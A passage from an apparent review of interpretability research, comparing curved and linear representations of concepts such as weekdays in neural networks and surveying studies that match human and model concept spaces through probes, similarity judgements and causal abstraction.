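| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the model's probability smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering in a straight line made the probability jump between non-adjacent days, and the model's most likely output near the midpoint was sometimes unrelated to the concept. Averaged over the four concepts, steering in a straight line moved the model 2.8 times as far from its normal behaviour as steering along the curve.

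Straight-line distance did fairly well for weekdays, probably because the curve is simple. On a perfect circle, straight-line distance and distance around the circle rank pairs of days in the same order, and only the spacing differs. A curve with more bends can bring distant values close together. The researchers found an extreme case in a network that predicts video of a car trying to escape from a valley. Activations for the wall at one end of the track were close to those for the goal at the other, and the correlation was 0.99 for distance along the curve but 0.06 for straight-line distance.

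Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a path along the behaviour manifold and searching for activations that would produce it. The search did not use the activation manifold. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the curved route with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The gap was larger for months and letters but smaller for ages, where the match was poor (0.47 against 0.24).

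These results are a serious problem for anyone who treats straight-line distance between activations as the distance between concepts. They also give some support to the view that models share structure with people, who tend to name a neighbouring day when they get the day wrong. But in all four language tasks the researchers knew the order of the values in advance, and the model's answer was itself a value of the concept. The researchers haven't tested whether concepts such as refusal or flattery lie on curves that could be fitted, and it isn't obvious how the values of such concepts would be ordered.

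Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues' *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied a quantity that varies continuously. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve, and the model's predictions for the next number gradually came to match the curve. As they varied the mean from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the model's activations traced a bent path.

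Linear probes could tell nine means apart with 87% accuracy at the first layer tested and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 worked only on nearby means and got worse further along the path. Probes for neighbouring means pointed in similar directions, and the direction changed gradually along the path, so reading the mean over the full range required a family of probes.

The researchers then tried to change the mean from 300 to 500 by moving the activations halfway towards those for 700. The predictions shifted to 500 but became much more spread out than they should have been. Steering along the bent path kept the spread closer to 100. Averaging the logarithms of two bell curves with the same spread gives another with that spread, centred halfway between them, so bell curves themselves don't make this problem inevitable. The bend comes from how this model stores the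 mean, and an analyst couldn't have predicted it from the concept alone.

### Whether anything lies between the days

An analyst who draws a smooth curve through seven points, one for each day of the week, has to choose the path between them. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring* and concluded that Llama 3.1 8B has seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

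They first repeated the steering at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The model's behaviour hardly changed near each day and then changed rapidly on the way to the next, like a staircase. Steering at layer 28 gave the smoother change that Wurgaft and colleagues had reported. Layer 28 is close to the output, so changes there affect the word probabilities fairly directly, and smooth results there are weak evidence of how earlier layers represent days.

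Next, they looked for anything that might lie between the days on the circle. Stating a clock time moved a day's activation round the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent time of day, but outside that plane.

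Uncertainty about the day didn't put activations in the gaps between days either. With a sentence like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days, and moved inwards as the two days became closer to equally likely. For days two apart, such as Monday and Wednesday, its average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. This helps linear probes, because a probe pointing at Monday would give a lower score to a less certain Monday. The score would roughly measure confidence, but not how close the time is to Monday.

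Finally, the researchers took nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. Activations for the same day were widely scattered at first. For each excerpt, the researchers then swapped in the other six days and subtracted the average activation of all seven. This reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the radius, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, which leaves the differences between them unchanged. The assumption that a direction stays the same in every context therefore holds fairly well for days of the week.

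Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays may be especially likely to form separate states because there are only seven of them, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. Part of the staircase arises because each day has its own word in the model's vocabulary, although a weaker version remained when they removed those words from the measurement. Their results undermine the habit of giving a meaning to every point on a fitted curve, but not the circular order of the days.

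### How much of this is still linear

A defender of linear explanations can accept most of these findings. The weekday circle lies in a flat plane, and a linear map with two outputs can read both coordinates from the activations. Engels and colleagues used such a map and agree that their circles are linear in this sense, objecting only to the idea that every feature has one dimension. The weekday circle also fits the definition of a linear representation that Lee and colleagues propose, which allows a label to be a vector. The defence is sound, but it changes what an analyst must supply. Labels for Mondays are enough to train a probe for Monday, whereas a map to the circle requires someone to decide beforehand that the human concept is a circle and where each day goes on it.

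Sometimes a linear probe fails because the analyst has chosen the wrong human concept. Linear probes of the Othello network did poorly when researchers labelled the stones black and white, but almost perfectly when they changed the labels to "my stone" and "your stone". Let m be 1 if a stone belongs to the player whose turn it is and 0 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turns and 0 on white's. A stone is white if exactly one of m and t is 1, and black otherwise. No weighted sum of m and t can separate the two colours, so a network that represents ownership and turn linearly may have no linear code for colour. A person looking at the board sees black and white stones, and would be unlikely to describe them by whose turn it is.

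No such change makes a linear explanation fit the networks in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a single running state, to repeat up to nine symbols. The smallest networks stored each symbol along its own direction, which was the same wherever the symbol occurred, and used the length of the vector to record its position.

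Storing the digits 7, 3 and 5 as the number 735 illustrates this. No fixed weight extracts the middle digit, because adding 10 to 735 raises that digit by 1, while adding 10 to 795 lowers it from 9 to 0. To read the middle digit, we first have to identify the 7 and subtract 700. The networks did something similar when they repeated a sequence, removing each symbol from the state after producing it. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because reading it means peeling off one layer at a time.

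To test the idea, the researchers tried to change one symbol in a stored sequence. If each position had its own subspace, swapping the contents of that subspace should change the symbol there. The swap worked 91% of the time in networks whose state had 512 numbers and every time in networks with 1,024, but never in those with 48 or 64. Adding the difference between two symbols' vectors, scaled according to position, worked 83% of the time with 48 numbers and 87% with 64. A linear probe couldn't decode the sequence from the networks with 64 numbers. Neither could a nonlinear probe that tried to decode all the positions at once, so allowing nonlinearity was not enough. The probes that succeeded removed the symbols one by one.

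The small networks had at most 64 dimensions, too few to give every symbol a separate direction for every position, which would have taken nearly 300. Csordás and colleagues note that large language models also have to represent far more features than they have dimensions. They suspect that similar codes could appear in those models, but they haven't checked. An onion code also suits only tasks that need the items in order, so it would be of limited use to a model that has to look items up in any order.

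## How closely human and model concept spaces match

Most studies of circles and curves in models used a shape that researchers already knew, such as the calendar or the colour wheel, but few concepts have a known shape. To find out whether a model arranges concepts such as tomatoes, tractors and wine as people do, researchers have to measure both arrangements and test whether a linear map converts one into the other.

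### A human space built from odd ones out

The largest measurements of human concepts use the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees photos of three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but pair the milk with the third object if it is wine.

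In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgements*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) applied this task to 1,854 objects. They collected 1.46 million choices from around 5,000 people, covering 0.14% of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets. They then trained a small network to give each object coordinates that predicted the choices. No coordinate could be negative, and a penalty pushed most of them to zero.

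In this method, the predicted probability that people pair objects i and j is exp(wᵢ · wⱼ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all three pairs. Suppose there are two coordinates, for food and drink, with the tomato at (1, 0), milk and wine both at (1, 1), and the table at (0, 0). The inner product of tomato and milk is 1. With the table as the third object, the other two products are 0, and the probability of pairing tomato and milk is e/(e + 2), or 58%. With wine as the third object, the probability falls to 21%, because milk and wine have a product of 2 and tomato and wine have a product of 1. A fixed space can therefore reproduce some effects of context, because the probability of choosing a pair depends on the other two pairs as well.

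The network learned 49 dimensions, and people gave most of them consistent labels, such as "food-related" or "red". New participants then judged every triplet of 48 objects, and the dimensions predicted the similarities between these objects almost as well as disagreement among the participants allowed. Hebart and others later enlarged the data to 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people, which gave 66 dimensions.

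Riesenhuber (2020) points out in *How the mind sees the world* that such a small sample of triplets is enough only if one assumes the space has few dimensions. The method also returns coordinates whatever choices people make, so producing a human space is no evidence that human concepts are geometric. Better evidence is how well the space predicts new choices. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) report in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* that the 66 dimensions predict 64.1% of held-out human choices, where guessing gives 33.3% and the best possible score is about 67.2%.

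The fit is impressive, but a theory that doesn't place concepts in a space could explain it too. Since the coordinates are never negative and mostly zero, each one can stand for a feature that an object has to some degree. The inner product adds up the features that two objects share, which is the shared-features term in Tversky's contrast model. The task also can't reveal asymmetric similarity, because it doesn't distinguish how similar the tomato is to the milk from how similar the milk is to the tomato.

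### Comparing two spaces

The comparison with a model usually goes as follows.

1. Researchers collect judgements about a set of objects from people, as ratings or as odd-one-out choices.
2. They fit a human space to the judgements, or list the similarity of every pair of objects in a matrix.
3. They do the same for the model, using either its activations or its own answers to the task.
4. They compare the two. Representational similarity analysis correlates the two matrices, pair by pair. Procrustes analysis shifts, rotates and uniformly resizes one set of points to bring it as close as possible to the other. A regression or reweighting may also stretch some dimensions more than others.
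5. If they have fitted a map, they test it on objects that they didn't use to fit it.
6. They compare the result with a ceiling, which depends on how much people disagree.

In a hypothetical example, people's concept space contains a tomato, a cucumber, a red fire engine and a green tractor. The four objects form a rectangle, with food and vehicles 4 units apart and red and green 3 units apart. In Model A's space, food and vehicles are 12 units apart and the two colours are 5 units apart. In Model B's space, food and vehicles are also 12 units apart, but colour does not affect an object's position.

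| Pairs | Distance for people | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind (tomato–cucumber, fire engine–tractor) | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Same colour (tomato–fire engine, cucumber–tractor) | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Neither (tomato–tractor, cucumber–fire engine) | 5 | 13 | 12 |

To correlate people with Model A, we subtract the mean from each column, which leaves −1, 0 and 1 for people and −5, 2 and 3 for the model. Each row counts twice because it covers two pairs. The correlation is 16/√(4 × 76), or 0.92. It rises to 1 if we compare only the order of the distances. Model B's correlation with people is 0.87, even though the model has no information about colour.

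The small difference between 0.92 and 0.87 matters a great deal for a linear explanation. Dividing Model A's kind axis by 3 and multiplying its colour axis by 0.6 reproduces the human space exactly. No linear map can do that for Model B, because it puts the tomato and the cucumber at the same point. In a Procrustes analysis, which distinguishes the two models better, Model A accounts for 94% of the variance in the human space and Model B for 64%.

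The ceiling exists because people give different answers. If 60% of people pick the tractor as the odd one out, no prediction can be right for more than 60% of them. Estimates for the 1,854 objects put the ceiling between 67% and 69%. Some papers report accuracy as a percentage of the ceiling, which makes models look better because random guessing already reaches about half of it. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between random guessing and the ceiling a model closes.

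### Fitting a linear map to human judgements

In 2018, Joshua Peterson and others applied the kind of repair that works for Model A to image classifiers. They gave each of a network's dimensions its own weight, so that the similarity of images x and y became w₁x₁y₁ + w₂x₂y₂ + …, and chose the weights that best reproduced people's similarity ratings.

As with a probe, a close fit means little when the map has more weights than there are data points, so researchers have to test the map on new objects. Holding out some of the pairs isn't strict enough, because the map could learn about tomatoes from one pair and use that to predict another pair that includes tomatoes.

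Lukas Muttenthaler and others have taken this work furthest. One of their studies, as described in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026), found that a vision model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on its agreement with people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. In *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Born and colleagues, 2024), they collected human similarity judgments at three levels of abstraction: coarse-grained, fine-grained and class-boundary. Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at another, since a model might separate animals from vehicles as people do but arrange dogs differently.

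Their most recent method, AligNet (2025), trains vision models on human similarity judgements and gives them more human-like conceptual hierarchies. This is useful for building models, but it is a different kind of evidence from fitting a linear map to an unchanged network. If the map brings the network close to human judgements on new objects, the network already had the information in linear form, whereas retraining may have added it.

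### Language models and the missing colours

Du and colleagues asked two models the 4.7 million odd-one-out questions given to the human participants. GPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision saw the photos. The researchers fitted 66 dimensions to each model's answers, to match the number for people. These dimensions predicted 56.7% of GPT-3.5's held-out choices and 63.4% of Gemini's, but these figures don't measure how well the models agreed with people.

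Du and colleagues found that 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. That threshold is rather low, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Still, people and both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology, though only people had specific dimensions for red and black. GPT-3.5 made some finer distinctions than people, with separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks.

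Xu and colleagues, who had LLaMA3-70B infer concepts from definitions, predicted the odd one out from similarities between the model's activations instead of using its answers. These predictions matched 52.4% of human choices, compared with 43.5% for FastText, which gives each word a single vector. LLaMA3-70B's score covered about 56% of the range between chance and the ceiling, and FastText's about 30%.

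They also tested the map from E_m to E_h directly, using regression to predict the human dimensions from the activations. The largest gaps were in dimensions for colour, followed by texture and shape. The model's wrong predictions showed much the same pattern. Part of these gaps may come from the test, because people saw photos while the model read definitions, and a definition of a fire engine needn't mention that it is red.

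Colour names form a rough loop in OpenAI's text embeddings, so the missing colours don't mean that language models lack all information about colour. A model can arrange colour names sensibly and still give little weight to the colours of objects such as tomatoes and fire engines.

Xu and colleagues had more success with named scales, such as the speed of animals. Across 52 combinations of category and feature, predictions from the model's representations had a median correlation of 0.82 with people's average ratings. The correlation exceeded 0.5 in 48 of the combinations and was weakest for the age of clothing. This is good evidence for grading claims about ordinary features, and it is stronger than the evidence that the whole arrangement of objects matches.

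### Smelling a flower and moving the torso

Objects in photographs are a narrow sample of concepts. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the scales measured properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is. Six covered the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five covered actions with parts of the body, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the torso.

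The researchers treated each word's ratings as coordinates and measured the straight-line distances between words. Pasta and roses both score highly for smell, but pasta is closer to noodles when taste and appearance are included. The researchers then correlated each model's distances with each person's. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the correlation was only slightly lower on the sensory scales than on the seven general ones, but about 0.2 lower on the action scales. For Google's PaLM and Gemini, it was a little over 0.2 lower on both the sensory and action scales.

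For each scale, the researchers tested whether a model agreed with a person less well than another person did. They found no sign of this for GPT-4 on any of the seven general scales, or on four of the six sensory scales and two of the five action scales. The other three models agreed with people less well than people agreed with one another on every sensory and action scale.

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, and ratings from models with visual training matched human ratings more closely on vision-related scales. A linear explanation would probably do better at separating exciting words from calm ones than at grading how people experience an object through touch or movement. This is a prediction, because the study used the models' written ratings and not their activations.

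### Whether the method changes the answer

A human concept space would be a poor target for a linear map if it changed whenever researchers changed the task they used to measure similarity. Researchers knew little about how far different similarity tasks measure the same thing, so *What does perceived similarity measure?* compares eight of them, with 100 people in each.

An earlier study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), found that human concept spaces built by different methods largely agree. It compared three spaces for 15 tools and 15 reptiles or amphibians. One came from features listed by Dutch-speaking Belgians, one from Americans' similarity judgments on triplets, and one from Americans' similarity ratings of pairs. Distances in the feature space accounted for 96% of the variance in the triplet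 space and 84% in the pairwise space, while the triplet and pairwise spaces shared 72% of their variance.

GPT-3's spaces agreed with one another less than the human spaces did. The spaces from its feature lists and triplet choices shared 72% of their variance, as much as the least similar pair of human spaces. The space from its pairwise ratings shared less than half its variance with either of the other two. Suresh and colleagues concluded that a language model may lack a stable conceptual core.

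The evidence for that conclusion was limited even in 2023. Of the 435 pairs of items, 225 pair a tool with an animal, and the human spaces built from triplets and ratings separated these two groups strongly but showed little structure within them. Two methods that agreed only on separating tools from animals would therefore appear to agree closely. The figures for people probably overstate how stable the structure within each group is, and GPT-3's trouble with one rating task may be weak evidence about its other representations.

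In more recent models, the measured match with human similarities still depends on the method. Du and colleagues compared human similarities with those implied by a model's answers and with the cosines between its activations. For Qwen2-VL, the correlation was 0.70 for answers but 0.42 for activations from the part that processes images. For Llama 3.1, it was 0.51 for answers and 0.49 for activations. Linear explanations are based on activations, so good agreement between a model's answers and people's doesn't establish that these explanations will work. The lower correlations for activations aren't decisive either, because a plain cosine gives every dimension equal weight, and a fitted map might match human similarities better.

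E and colleagues found that even the wording of the prompt affects how closely a model matches human choices. Their largest Qwen3-VL model matched 37.1% of human choices when it had to answer immediately, barely better than guessing, and 55.4% when the prompt told it to think step by step.

### Newer and larger models

More capable models don't reliably have concepts closer to people's. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open models and GPT-5.4 on 128 of the objects Hebart and colleagues had used. Each open model answered 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more like a third. The researchers fitted a 30-dimensional space to the answers and compared it with the human space by Procrustes analysis.

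Among the open models, those with higher scores on BigBenchHard, a test of varied and difficult tasks, tended to match the human space more closely (a correlation of 0.74). GPT-5.4 appears to be an exception to this trend, since it matched the human space less well than some open models with much lower scores. The old FastText vectors matched it notably well.

Instruction tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a close match. It also predicted a closer match when the study was repeated with 213 words for emotions. This effect may partly reflect skill at the task, because the model spaces were built from the models' answers, and a model that misunderstands the question will produce a poor space whatever its activations contain. The match was worse for animals and food than for furniture and containers, and worse for words with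 several meanings.

E and colleagues tried to close the gap by training models on human choices together with explanations of those choices. For each choice, they identified which of the 66 dimensions had influenced it most and had another model write an explanation based on that dimension. The smallest Qwen3-VL model improved from 53.4% to 56.8%, and the largest from 55.4% to 56.2%, against a ceiling of 68.7%. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL, reached 59.3% on a smaller set of test questions, about 73% of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

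For 48 objects, training also raised the correlation between Qwen2.5-VL's similarity matrix and the human one from 0.73 to 0.81. This looks like a much closer match than the 59.3% figure because each entry in a similarity matrix summarises many choices, so some of the individual disagreements cancel out. A model's matrix can therefore match the human one well even if the model often fails to predict what a person will choose.

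### Categories without typicality

Human and model concepts can also match on categories but differ on their members. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used 1,049 items in 34 categories from the classic studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. For each of more than 40 models, they grouped the items' vectors with k-means, which looks for compact clusters. They measured how well the clusters matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average score across models, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. BERT-large, which is small by current standards, scored 0.60.

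Models matched human judgments of typicality less well. Shani and colleagues compared people's typicality ratings with the cosine similarity between the vectors for each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". For most models the correlation was below 0.2, and the highest they highlight is 0.38, for BERT. Layers that separated the categories best tended to track typicality worse. These results are a strong reason not to use plain cosine similarity as a measure of typicality, but they don't rule out other linear methods. The vector for the word "bird" needn't lie near the vectors for typical birds, and nobody fitted a probe to the ratings.

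They also argue that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. Their measure adds two costs, and lower is better:

L = complexity + β × distortion.

Complexity measures, in bits, how much knowing an item's cluster narrows down which item it is. For eight items in two clusters of four, it is 1 bit, because knowing the cluster cuts the possibilities from eight to four. Distortion is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its cluster. L is complexity plus β times distortion, with β set to 1. The models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories for every number of clusters tested.

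This comparison favours the models because k-means looks for low-distortion clusters, whereas the human categories come from experiments that deliberately included poor examples, such as bats for the bird category. The result shows that human categories aren't the most compact way to divide a model's vectors, but it is much weaker evidence that people and models store concepts by different principles.

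### Averages and individuals

All these human spaces pool people's judgements, and the result may not match any one person's. Suppose half of people judge the tomato, cucumber, fire engine and tractor only by kind, and the other half only by colour. For each person, two objects are 0 apart if they match and 1 apart if they don't. On average, objects that share a kind or a colour are then 0.5 apart, and the rest are 1 apart. A model with exactly these average distances has a correlation of 1 with the pooled distances but only 0.5 with any individual's.

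The same model would agree with people better than they agree with one another. Two people who judge the same way have a correlation of 1, and two who judge differently have a correlation of −0.5, so the average for two people picked at random is 0.25. GPT-4's success on the general scales could have a similar explanation, because a model that gives roughly the average answer can match each person as well as another person does, without sharing anyone's concepts.

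The odd-one-out data can't show how much individuals differ, because the 12,340 participants made 4.7 million choices, or about 380 each, which is far too few to fit 66 dimensions for 1,854 objects for each person. The participants were also online workers who were comfortable with technology and spoke English. Suresh and colleagues' results suggest that group averages can be similar in Belgium and the United States, at least for tools and reptiles, but these averages don't show how much two Belgians differ. To explain a model to a doctor in that doctor's own concepts, an analyst would need that doctor's judgements, and might need a different linear map for the next doctor.

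## Explanations that drop the linear restriction

If no linear map takes a model's activations to a doctor's concepts, an analyst could try a nonlinear one. Such a map can bend a boundary, unroll a circle or multiply two coordinates, so it could fit human concepts of almost any shape. But it might fit them just as well if the model had nothing like those concepts.

### Why researchers prefer linear maps

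Suppose a layer encodes whether a shape is black (x = 1) and whether it is a triangle (y = 1), but the network never computes whether exactly one of these is true. A linear probe on this layer can't pick out the shapes for which exactly one is true. A probe that can multiply will pick them out without error by computing x + y − 2xy, and the analyst will credit the network with a concept that only the probe has computed.

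Powerful probes can also memorise their answers, and in 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. If the real task is to predict each word's part of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar doesn't help with these labels, so a probe can only learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In an invented example, a linear probe that scores 95% on the real task and 70% on the control task has a selectivity of 25 points, while a flexible probe that scores 96% and 92% has a selectivity of 4. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that nonlinear probes were hardly more accurate than linear ones but far less selective.

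Control tasks don't solve the problem with the black triangles, though, because a probe could be bad at memorising thousands of words and still be able to multiply two numbers.

Linear maps are also used because networks process their activations largely through linear operations. Each component of a language model starts by multiplying the activation, usually after rescaling it, by fixed weights. If a linear probe can extract a concept from a layer, the next component could in principle extract it in one step too. Linear probes are therefore a sensible place to start, but nonlinear steps follow the multiplication, so the network can also use information that no linear probe would find.

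The leading laboratories still use linear tools. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a language model represents at its middle layers. They fit a separate map to each cluster of activations, but then combine the maps into a single linear map for each layer.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Intervening on a network is meant to detect when a probe has computed a concept for itself, because changing that concept shouldn't then change the network's behaviour in the predicted way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines this safeguard in causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. It shows that interventions can't replace a linear restriction when the map between the network and the algorithm is flexible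 enough.

1. The analyst proposes an algorithm. For a sentence like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the algorithm might record whether the giver was the first or second person named, and then answer with the other name.
2. The analyst trains a reversible map that converts a layer's activation into new coordinates, and reserves some of these for the algorithm's record.
3. The network reads two sentences. The analyst copies the reserved coordinates from one to the other, converts the result back into an activation and lets the network finish.
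4. If the network's answer is the one the algorithm would give after the same swap, the trial counts as a match. The score is the share of matches on new sentences.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm matches every network perfectly, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
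- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers swaps between values that actual inputs produce, as in step 3. The second condition ensures that no two inputs produce the same activation, so a sufficiently flexible map can determine the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and select an activation that makes the network produce that output. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists.

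The theorem proves that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from data. The experiments are more worrying because they did learn such maps. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task with the names, yet a nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. Untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their score rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

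In another experiment, a small network was given two pairs of items and learned to answer yes if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the match to the proposed algorithm was much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which an analyst might take as evidence of where the network performs the computation. With nonlinear maps, the difference disappeared. One algorithm, which only copied the first item, scored about 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was still too small.

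This shows that an analyst needs some restriction, because without one a perfect match carries almost no information. The useful alternatives to linear maps therefore have restrictions of their own, but nobody has a principled way to choose how much flexibility to allow. None of this shows that networks store concepts linearly.

### Regions and local directions

Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions in 2022. As with a concept activation vector, the analyst collects examples with and without a concept, but then trains a classifier that compares each new activation with the stored examples. In simplified form, the score is the activation's total similarity to the concept's examples minus its total similarity to the others. Similarity falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model uses almost the same arithmetic. With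 the similarities from the earlier example of that model, a black square scores 1.04 − 0.4 = 0.64 for the exactly-one category and a black triangle scores −0.64, so the method separates shapes that no flat boundary can separate.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's method assumes that things near known examples of a concept also belong to it, but the examples can form separate clusters, like black swans and white ones. They found that the regions it produces classified examples more accurately than flat boundaries did, and that the resulting explanations agreed better with human annotations.

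The gain comes with two drawbacks. First, the method scores the link between zebras and stripes by the share of zebra photos that fall inside the stripe region. This measures whether the two occur together, not whether the zebra score responds to stripes. Second, the method depends on distances between activations. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that rotating the whole space leaves the explanation unchanged, but slanting or stretching it can change which examples are nearby. A flat boundary stays flat and separates the same examples after any reversible linear transformation. This difference matters because training may do little to determine a network's distances.

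Concept gradients, which Andrew Bai and others also proposed in 2022, let the direction of a concept vary from place to place. The analyst trains a function g, which may be nonlinear, to predict the concept. If f is the network's score for a class, the concept gradient at a point is

(∇f · ∇g) / |∇g|²,

which estimates how much f changes for each unit of change in the concept. When g is linear and its weights have length 1, this is the sensitivity that TCAV uses.

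If the exactly-one category is represented by g = x + y − 2xy and the network's score is f = 3g, the gradient of g is (1, −1) at the black square and (−1, 1), the opposite direction, at the white triangle. The concept gradient is 3 in both places, matching the factor in f = 3g. A fixed direction of length 1 along (1, −1) would give a sensitivity of about 4.2 at the black square and −4.2 at the white triangle, and an analyst who averaged them would conclude that the concept made no difference.

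Bai and others found that concept gradients outperformed concept activation vectors on artificial and real data. The method doesn't assume that a concept has the same direction in every context, but it still requires the concept to vary smoothly. It also has the old problem that a flexible function g may compute a concept the network doesn't have.

### Spaces for concepts with many values

"Animal" covers lions, sparrows and thousands of other things, so a single direction may not be enough to represent it. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared ten ways of representing six such concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four language models. They wanted a representation to be exclusive, containing nothing but the concept, and complete, containing all of it.

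Several of the methods use an affine subspace, a flat space such as a line or plane that needn't pass through the origin. Every point in it is an offset b plus some combination of a few directions. The offset is the average of the activations recorded just before the model would produce a word for the concept, such as "Egypt" at the end of a sentence about the Great Pyramid.

To test a representation, they drew random points from it. They then blended each point s into the model's activation h while the model answered an unrelated prompt:

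new activation = (1 − α)h + αs,

where α sets the strength of the intervention. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 for whether they expressed the concept, whether they were fluent and whether they followed the prompt. A diversity score, also from 0 to 2, was highest when the answers spread evenly over many animals and many kinds of animal. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which punishes a single weakness. A method that scored 2, 2 and 2 but only 0.5 for diversity would get 1.14, although its ordinary average is 1.63.

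On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, the best affine method averaged 1.59 and the best single direction averaged 1.04. Most of this advantage seems to come from the offset. The affine subspaces passed through the concept's average activation, while the single directions passed through the origin. Affine scores hardly changed between 1 dimension and 16, and drawing points evenly in every direction around the average, without choosing any directions, scored 1.39. This last method did much worse on the other three models, so the choice of directions matters too.

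Appapogu and colleagues suggest that the importance of the centre may indirectly support thinking of concepts as prototypes rather than directions. That is reasonable for these models, but the average of a concept's activations may not be what people would consider its most typical member.

For the days of the week, they also tested a curve fitted through the days in order. These are the overall scores on the three larger models:

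| Model | Single direction (difference of means) | Affine subspace (differences of means) | Curve through all seven days | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.33 | 1.76 | 1.93 | 1.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.39 | 1.81 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.55 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.80 |

No method consistently beat simply instructing the model, in the prompt, to include the concept in its answer. This matters more for controlling a model than for explaining one, because a successful prompt doesn't show how the model represents days.

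The benchmark has a weakness as a test of human concepts. Its diversity score rewards an even spread, but people consider some animals much more typical than others. A representation that favoured typical animals, as people might, could therefore score lower.

### Sums of convex regions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative that draws partly on Gärdenfors. The paper studies DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, which divides a picture into patches and computes an activation for each. It proposes that each activation is a sum of points from several convex regions. One region might have different animals at its corners, another colours and a third textures. A patch's activation could then be the sum of a point near the rabbit corner of the first region, one near brown in the second and one near fluffy in the third.

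Suppose the animal region is a line segment from fox at (0, 0) to rabbit at (4, 0), and the colour region is a line segment from white at (0, 0) to brown at (0, 3). A patch that is three-quarters rabbit and two-thirds brown is at (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2). The possible sums fill a rectangle, so the patch can only move as far as the rabbit end of the animal segment, whereas it could move along a concept direction without limit.

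Part of the idea follows from how the model works. Each attention head takes a weighted average of vectors, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1, so its result lies in the convex region between those vectors. The model then adds the heads' outputs together. But the vectors depend on the input image and change with every image, so the design doesn't guarantee that the averages are between fixed landmarks such as "rabbit" and "brown".

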